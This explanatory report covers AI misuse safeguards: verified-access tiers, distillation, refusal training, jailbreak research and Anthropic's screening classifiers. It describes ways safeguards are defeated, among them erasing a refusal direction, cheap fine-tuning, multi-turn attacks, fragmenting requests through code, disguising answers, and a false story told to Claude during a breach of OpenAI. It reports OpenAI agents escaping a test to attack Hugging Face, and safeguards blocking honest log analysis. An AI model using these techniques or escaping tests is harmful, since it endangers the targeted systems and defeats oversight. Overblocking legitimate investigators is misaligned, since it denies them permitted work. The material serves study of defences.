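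An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team, whose job is to attack its employer's systems, needs proof of an established security programme, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and evidence of skill such as professional certificates. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Some activities are forbidden in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

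Several requirements concern the account more than the person. Red teams must run background checks and use devices that their organisation controls. API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach the model, must change at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they will not work with the Defense tier. These rules make sense because anyone who steals a vetted account gets the access its owner was granted.

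The programme also includes reviews similar to OpenAI's in 2020. A security firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and clients see only the finished work. It also accepts some defensive products whose users can't direct the model, but not yet products that let customers write their own prompts. As in 2020, developers trust open-ended applications least, but now only for abilities they consider dangerous.

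Anthropic opened access to biology later and more cautiously. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it loosened the classifier enough to cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed off limits. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the difficulty with the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request to do that kind of work looks much the same whether it comes from a pharmacologist or from someone who wants to poison people.

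Anthropic runs the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in a biology access programme. OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT‑Rosalind, described in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). It opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026, but *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription alone does not give customers access. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology can apply for a lower tier of access by describing themselves and their planned uses.

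The two companies justify their schemes differently. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI calls it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and says it wants objective criteria that software can increasingly apply. Anthropic makes that kind of central decision for its top tier, which involves a government review. The schemes differ little at the lower end, where both companies admit individuals after an identity check.

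Verification establishes who someone is and what they have done before, but not what they will do next, and a hostile state could presumably set up a real testing firm with real certificates. Verification does make the consequences of being caught more serious. A criminal with a false name can open another account, but a testing firm that loses access under its own name may also lose clients. The burden falls on honest people with few credentials. A small firm without industry accreditation needs, among other requirements, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers before it can write exploits with Claude.

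### The Pentagon and the limits of a promise

Verification does not help when a known customer rejects the developer's rules. Anthropic sought assurances from the US Defense Department that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that endanger national security. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

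In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding it to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. According to the firm, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

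A developer can enforce a usage policy only if it can observe use, adjust the model or cut off access. Each of these powers would also let a private company interfere with a military customer's operations. Military customers therefore have the strongest reasons to refuse enforcement and the best means of doing so, even though they are also the customers with the most power to do harm.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the same department in February 2026. Its published account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), lists similar red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues that usage policies alone are a weak safeguard. It says it supplies the model only through the cloud and not on devices in the field, where it could be used to steer a weapon. It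 also says it runs its own safety systems on the model and keeps staff with security clearances involved. If the government broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract.

Most of this protection comes from where the model runs and who operates it, so it is closer to a restriction on access than to a promise, and probably sturdier for that reason. But outsiders can't check it, because the work is classified, and OpenAI's staff would have to recognise a forbidden use from inside a system where the customer controls much of the information. For example, analysing a large set of phone records may be lawful intelligence work or mass surveillance, depending on whose records they are and how the agency got them. OpenAI's remaining remedy is to end the contract, but the government has shown it can punish that, and Anthropic's experience must make any supplier hesitate to do it.

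### Distillation

In the Pentagon dispute, a known customer refused the terms. Developers also face customers who accept the terms under false names and then ignore them to carry out distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models, as Reuters explained in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers therefore rely mainly on their contracts, because no criminal law prohibits distillation itself.

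Control of access has not worked well. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary traffic. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

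Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting answers from its models. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. Early detection gave Anthropic a good view of the operation, but a ban could not recover the millions of answers already collected.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice as standard. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Diplomats and intelligence agencies are now dealing with the developers' losses, which suggests that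 the developers expect to recover little by suing for breach of contract.

### Whom a contract can bind

A usage policy is most effective against customers who are identifiable, have assets and want to keep their access. A hospital software company or a bank will have its lawyers read the rules and will mostly follow them. The policy also establishes who is responsible for a violation. For instance, before a security firm can offer a Claude-based service to clients, Anthropic asks for the name of a company officer who signs off on it. Finally, the policy lets the developer remove a customer without first proving a crime. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access to its security programme at its sole discretion.

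These powers all depend on the developer knowing who the customer is and controlling the servers. An anonymous user has agreed to the same terms as the bank but has nothing to lose by breaking them, so the developer has to catch the request itself. It can't do that when someone else holds the weights, and can at most ask a court to enforce a licence against a known company. OpenAI deliberately gave up its control over GPT-2 in 2019. A successful distiller takes a smaller share of a developer's control without permission, by building a new model with some of the original's abilities. The new model's owner can publish its weights under any terms or none.

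## Refusals trained into the model

A model can refuse a harmful request even when the developer knows nothing about the customer who sent it. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a malware tutorial as readily as a recipe, so developers then train it to refuse, usually with a mixture of methods.

### How developers train refusals

The simplest method trains the model on example answers, some of which are polite refusals. This quickly produces a model that refuses obviously harmful requests, but the examples cover only what somebody thought to include.

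Preference ratings extend the training to answers that nobody wrote in advance. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick. Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards high-scoring answers. If raters choose a refusal over a bomb recipe, the model learns to refuse such requests. If they also dislike needless refusals, it learns to avoid those too, and the developer has to balance the two.

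Human ratings are expensive, and it is hard to infer a rule from thousands of them, so some developers write the rules down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and compares answers using a list of principles, and its judgments replace many of the human ratings. OpenAI's rule-based rewards split a policy into small clauses and score an answer on each, for example on whether a refusal is judgmental.

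With these methods, the model learns from the results of applying a policy and may never see the policy itself. OpenAI changed this with deliberative alignment, which it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant safety policy, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the request, so that the new model learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted. Finally, OpenAI trains the new model further with reinforcement learning.

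### From refusals to safe completions

Even with the policy in its reasoning, o3 relied heavily on how a request sounded. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, asked it twice for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the prompt read like a technical exercise, but refused when the prompt was blunter. Either request could have been innocent, since the material is common in fireworks, but the details would have been equally useful to a bomber in both cases.

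"From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions", a 2025 OpenAI paper, criticizes the yes-or-no choice that refusal training sets up. The model judges the user's intent from the prompt and then either complies fully or declines. This works poorly for dual-use subjects such as virology, where a general answer is often harmless but a detailed one isn't. Whoever writes the policy has to block the whole subject or risk the model giving harmful details.

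For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to judge its own answer instead. The model can answer directly, give a safe completion (general guidance without the operational details), or decline while offering alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

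Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that suggests a safer way to do the job might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the most useful answer that stays within the policy. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to depend on whether a prompt asked for instructions or advice, and now depends on whether the answer would make it materially easier to do harm. The model still refuses users who say they intend to hurt someone, even if the information they request is harmless.

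Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. The model trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Its helpfulness score on malicious prompts was more than one point higher on a four-point scale, though part of that gain came from the scoring rule, which gives any flat refusal the lowest mark. But human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%, and they rated the two about equally safe.

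The mistakes also became less serious. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, the share that could cause moderate or high harm fell from 42.7% for o3 to 14.7% for GPT-5, although GPT-5 was also better in other ways. These tests drew on ordinary traffic, so they don't show how safe completions fare against someone who collects many partial answers and assembles them.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it answers, so that the model still declines but also explains why and suggests something constructive.

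### The Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out much of what the company wants its models to do. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by authority. A few root rules from OpenAI come first, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by the instructions of the developer whose application uses the model, and then the user's. The model should do what developers and users ask unless the request falls into a specific category that calls for a refusal or a safe completion. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced an earlier version, said the document was meant to cover every reason for refusing.

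This is the reverse of the whitelist that early safety writers wanted, because whatever the list leaves out is allowed.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

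The change is smaller than it sounds. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions essentially the same. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the new document and that it is still exploring how to train them to do so. If the training works, a model could refuse something dangerous that no list mentions, but it would also weigh more considerations, which would give a dishonest user more to argue about.

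### Why refusals fail

The best-known explanation of jailbreaks is from 2023. In *Jailbroken*, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt traced them to two causes.

One reason trained refusals sometimes fail is that a model's training objectives can conflict. Developers train the same network to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but someone can write a prompt in which refusing would mean breaking another strongly trained habit, and the model sometimes follows that habit instead of refusing.

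The other cause is that safety training is narrower than pretraining. Pretraining covers nearly every way people write, including obscure languages and formats, while safety training covers a much smaller set of requests, mostly in ordinary wording. A model can therefore understand a request that looks nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

Wei and his co-authors built attacks from these two ideas and tried them on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. The attacks worked on every prompt in a set of unsafe requests taken from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers argued that making models larger would not by itself fix the problem, because scale does not resolve competing objectives and can widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers.

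Developers have reduced both problems since then. A model that reasons about a policy can recognise an unfamiliar version of a forbidden request, and a reward that combines helpfulness with safety discourages the model from sacrificing one for the other. Astra refuses far more of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts than its predecessor did, but enough still get through that someone who keeps trying can succeed.

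In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of their answers. When the researchers gave a model without safety training the opening words of a refusal, it usually went on to refuse, and was nearly as safe as the trained model. Much of the safety training had therefore taught models how to begin a refusal. If a model gets past the opening words without refusing, the training does little to make it refuse later in the answer.

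Qi's group also tried to fix the weakness by training models on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. This made the models more robust against several kinds of attack, but *ALTSTEER*, from August 2026, still describes safety that centres on refusals as prone to being shallow and brittle.

Also in 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases across a model's activations. In each of 13 open chat models, the researchers found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

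In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that several independent directions in a model's activations can control refusal, rather than the single direction described in earlier work. In the same year, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the internal sign of harm in place. If that holds for newer models, a probe that reads the activations could detect harmful requests even when the model answers them.

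All this work on internals used models with public weights. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat it on Astra or Fable.

### Training refusals away

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed them from the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's open model. They used a single graphics processor and spent less than $200, a tiny fraction of what Meta had spent on training the model. The model then refused about 1% of harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

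One would expect this if safety training leaves a model's abilities in place. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Qi and others found in 2023 that further training on harmless data made models somewhat less likely to refuse, so a company may weaken a model's refusals just by adapting it for its own business.

Refusals in an open model therefore restrain people who use it unmodified or through a company that keeps the refusals in place. A criminal group with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data withstands this kind of retraining better.

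### A theorem about long prompts

Refusals may not be reliable even on a developer's own servers, where nobody else can change the weights. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, if training makes bad conduct rare but not impossible, some prompt will bring it back.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

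P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model assigns to any piece of text. P₋ is a badly behaved component of P, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. Safety training makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights, in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If a sentence is more typical of the bad component than of the good one, then the text that follows is more likely to come from the bad component too. After a prompt of *n* sentences, the odds are

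(odds of bad to good) = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

On a logarithmic scale, each sentence adds an amount to the total, measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

Suppose α is one in a million. The prompt then has to supply log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, to make the bad component as likely as the good one. If each sentence supplies half a nat, it multiplies the odds by about 1.65. After 28 sentences, the prompt has supplied 14 nats, and the bad component is slightly more likely than the good one. Better training that makes α a thousand times smaller, one in a billion, only raises the requirement to 42 sentences.

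The theorem is about the model's average conduct. Wolf and colleagues assume a function that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The bad component's average score never rises above a negative number γ. Each sentence drawn from the bad component supplies more than β nats on average. A prompt then exists that brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is

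(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 35 sentences.

They extended the result to some common defences. A developer can put a hidden instruction to behave well in front of every conversation, but the length of the attacker's prompt then only has to grow in proportion to the length of the instruction. Generating *n* answers and showing the user the best one adds log *n* to the evidence the attacker's prompt must supply. At half a nat per sentence, the attacker needs about nine more sentences if the developer chooses among 100 answers.

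The measured values are worse for the defender than the worked example. In experiments with Meta's Llama models, α was far below one in a million, with log(1/α) between 18 and 30. But β was between 5 and 20 nats per sentence, so a few sentences were enough to reach the tipping point. In one experiment, Llama 2's chat model reached it after about three. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the version without safety training. They conjectured that the training makes bad conduct rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out.

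The formula for P assumes almost nothing, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. The proof's main assumptions are that one component of the mixture stays bad whatever the prompt is, and that its sentences remain distinguishable from the good component's however long the text gets. Nobody can extract the true bad component from a real model, so the experiments used a copy of the model trained to behave badly. The experiments tested attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem does not cover whether the model can carry out a task correctly, as it must to write a working exploit. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, and a developer could cap the length of prompts or use a separate program to look for prompts full of bad sentences.

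The argument doesn't apply if α is zero, because no amount of evidence can raise odds of zero. Design restrictions are meant to make α zero. AlphaZero has no component that writes malware, so no prompt can make it produce any. The case is less clear for a language model, which gives at least a tiny probability to every string of text. But a model that has never learned virology has no component that reliably gives correct answers about it, so a long prompt can't select one.

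### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many safety tests send a model one harmful prompt and count how often it refuses. In May 2026 the technology company Cisco compared this with attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. It tested 15 closed models from five companies, with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these success rates for the attacker:

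| Model | One prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | Low single digits | 11–16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

The worst result was 88%, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on roughly halved the rate. That fits the idea that models recognise more of the requests they should refuse when they reason before answering, though one model is weak evidence.

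An attacker in a conversation can adjust after a refusal, so some of the increase comes from having more chances. The tests also counted profanity and unqualified professional advice as failures, so Gemini's 73% is not the rate at which it gave away weapons designs. The rankings are more informative. Nova 2 Lite looked weak on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn failure rate of all, and Amazon's other two Nova models also did better in conversation than on single prompts. More than half of the 15 models had a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two tests, so a buyer who looks only at single-prompt scores could easily pick the wrong model.

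Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not necessarily predict the opposite, because it compares a conversation with the ideal single prompt, however long that prompt must be. Under the theorem, an attacker needs more text in total in a conversation, because the model's own refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the good component. The single prompts in a standard test are fixed in advance, and probably few come close to the ideal.

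Anthropic argued more broadly against simple refusal tests in a paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard summarised. In one example, a romance scam, the user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but the whole conversation suggests the user is looking for vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. It also cautions against automated judges that mark a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning.

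### What a refusal can take into account

Most people who ask a model for something harmful presumably ask once, in plain words, rather than carefully building a thirty-sentence prompt, and refusals work best against these simple requests. The strongest models in Cisco's tests complied with only a few per cent of single prompts. Yuan and colleagues, who wanted to replace refusal training, granted that it works against openly malicious requests. Refusals that stop most impulsive or unskilled users prevent some harm even if an expert can get around them.

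A model trained to refuse can also take context into account, which a fixed limit can't. A model with no knowledge of drug overdoses can't help a poisoner, but it can't help a nurse or a frightened parent either. The trained model can answer the parent and decline when the user has just described wanting to kill someone. Anthropic's November paper points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but someone in danger may need a kind answer and directions to human help.

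However, most of the context comes from the user, who may be lying. In September 2026 the security firm Hacktron AI disclosed that it had used Claude to break into OpenAI's systems. Claude refused at one point but continued after being given a false account of the target. India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems* describes how three researchers found a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum and another in its sign-in system, and used them to take over employees' accounts. They reached OpenAI's internal code repository less than 72 hours after their first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They then reported the flaws, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

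The case is limited evidence about ordinary users. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the team had a special version of Claude for qualified security practitioners, and OpenAI was inviting people to look for flaws through its bug bounty programme. The refusal was also a smaller obstacle than Claude's lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions to produce a working exploit, and the team succeeded only with the next model, Opus 5. The false account still matters, because Anthropic knew from its vetting who the researchers were, but Claude could not learn from that vetting what they were attacking.

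OpenAI's new Model Spec addresses one version of this problem. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if someone describes the task as a simulation or a test. That would help against a user who pretends that a live system is a practice target, but it would do little against one who admits that the system is real and lies about having permission.

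Safeguards can also block honest users. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attack logs, but Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The logs were full of live attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The blocks may have come from classifiers rather than the models' own refusals, but either would have had the same difficulty. The team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own hardware and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events.

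## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Safety training teaches one model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these goals. A classifier that only screens requests and answers does not have this conflict, and a developer can retrain it after a new attack without changing the main model.

Anthropic has published two generations of its screening system, Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

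### From written rules to a trained filter

The constitution in the name is a plain-English list of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the published example, which is about chemical weapons, the harmful part covers acquiring, making, formulating and delivering the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. The harmless part is much longer. It includes household cleaners, school chemistry and making a sandwich, as well as crimes that involve no chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is supposed to stop only chemical weapons. When the researchers left out the training data based on the harmless part, the classifiers caught far fewer jailbreaks.

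A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, then answers to them, and another model discards any accidental refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier is trained on the same content in many forms.

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models with further training. The input classifier reads the prompt and also blocks attempts to teach the model a cipher, whatever the encoded text says. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the text. It can't take back what the user has already seen, so a late stop is a partial failure. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system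 stopped the text too late in 117 cases.

The researchers set the thresholds by trying many pairs of values for the two classifiers and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One such limit was half a percentage point of extra refusals on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

### What the 2025 tests measured

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody submitted a technique that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The more successful attackers mostly rephrased questions to sound harmless or drew out very long answers that scored points through length, so the grading probably overstated their success.

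One submission looked like a universal jailbreak, but it exploited a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers reasonably did not count this against the classifiers, but the bug would have been as useful to an attacker as a classifier failure.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second system, covering only chemical weapons, with a smaller classifier model, more training data and a longer list of harmless topics. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers and required 23.7% more computation. Automated jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model with only its safety training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

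The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, while the 0.38% comes from a different system. The closest link between the two results is a set of improved classifiers that kept the prototype's broader subject matter. They refused about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of a replayed sample of the human attacks than the prototype had. But the attackers had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and people who could probe the improved version might have done better.

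The replayed sample also shows roughly how much each safeguard contributed. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, because the attackers had often changed the question so much that the answer was no longer useful. Safety training brought this down to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

Wrongly flagged questions mostly affected people who know chemistry. The second system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam but 26% of graduate-level chemistry questions. The researchers found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so they expect the problem to shrink.

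They also tried to estimate how much an imperfect filter hinders somebody who needs help with a long process. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each one with full instructions but only a 50% chance with partial instructions. With an unguarded model, the chance of completing all 50 steps is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Suppose instead that the classifiers allow full instructions for 60% of the steps and partial ones for the rest, which is roughly what the best attacker managed. The average chance per step drops to 77%, and the chance of finishing drops to about two in a million. The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step and never recovers from a mistake, so the true benefit must be smaller. But it explains why Anthropic concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks and tolerates letting some single answers through.

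### Screening the whole exchange

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers. The round described in the 2025 paper found none, so this was presumably a later one. Further tests exposed two broad weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through something innocent, such as a large body of code, and have the model put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

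Such jailbreaks make the model perform worse. On a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 74% to as low as 32% under some of them. Others reduce performance much less, and Anthropic worries that attackers will find more of those.

To catch disguised answers, Anthropic used the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased the classifiers' compute use by 50%. The two-stage cascade saved more compute than the exchange classifier had added. Its first stage uses little compute and can be oversensitive, because the exchanges it flags only go on to a second check.

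The first stage in the final version is a linear probe, which scores each token by multiplying every activation of the main model by a learned weight and adding up the results. It then averages the scores over roughly the last 16 tokens, so that one alarming word does not stop a harmless answer. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may start innocently, so the researchers made the training concentrate on the tokens with the highest scores for harm. The training therefore penalizes high scores in a harmless exchange heavily, but low scores in the innocent opening of a harmful one almost not at all.

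The probe costs next to nothing. On Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, it would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining a classifier with a probe worked better than using either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with a probe, so pairing two classifiers helped less. The probe alone flagged more harmless science questions.

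Anthropic's researchers compared four versions. In this table, a serious breach is a technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
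| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The fortyfold saving Anthropic reports is the drop from 150 to 3.5, measured against the most expensive design in the table. Measured against the 2025 design, the saving is nearly thirtyfold. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

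The refusal rate of 0.05%, measured over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a much larger improvement on the published 2025 figure of 0.38% than on the rebuilt 2025 design's rate of 0.073%. Most of the drop from the published figure must therefore have come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps better training data, different thresholds or different traffic. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the final system.

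Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious breach, which took 30 hours, and no technique that got the system to answer all eight questions. That is a good result, but one breach is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were the cascade's 0.009 per thousand attempts, about two breaches would be expected, and finding only one would not be surprising.

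### The safety margin

A lower threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic can widen the margin to be surer of catching harmful requests, and for Fable 5 it made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch.

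For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- **High-risk dual use** includes breaking into systems and writing exploits. Security professionals do this every day with permission, but Fable 5 blocks it because the classifier can't tell who has permission.
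- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic is not very concerned about these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them, and they make up much of the margin.
- **Benign uses** include debugging and analysing logs. The classifiers should let these through, and any blocks are false positives.

In July, Hugging Face's security team wanted to analyze logs, but Anthropic's safeguards hindered the work. The classifier that Anthropic added in June, after a reported bypass, also flags more ordinary coding and debugging.

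The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request just past the boundary may only reach material in the margin, which Anthropic would have liked to allow anyway. By this reasoning, a jailbreak matters only if it reaches well beyond the margin. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic decides both where the margin lies and whether a given jailbreak stayed inside it, so outsiders have good reason to want details of both decisions.

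A developer who wants fewer false positives can raise the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or train a classifier that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Anthropic says it took the second approach in August 2026, with the update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. It had launched the model with a very broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Staff then rewrote the constitution to specify harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. After the update, users could get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework.

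According to Anthropic, the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use biology. The announcement doesn't say how many such requests the classifier missed before or after the change, so it is hard to judge how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower margin. It also helped that the old classifier blocked nearly everything, which left many easy mistakes to correct.

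### Rare harms and frequent false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.05% of the others:

- Harmful requests blocked: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmful requests missed: 5
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000

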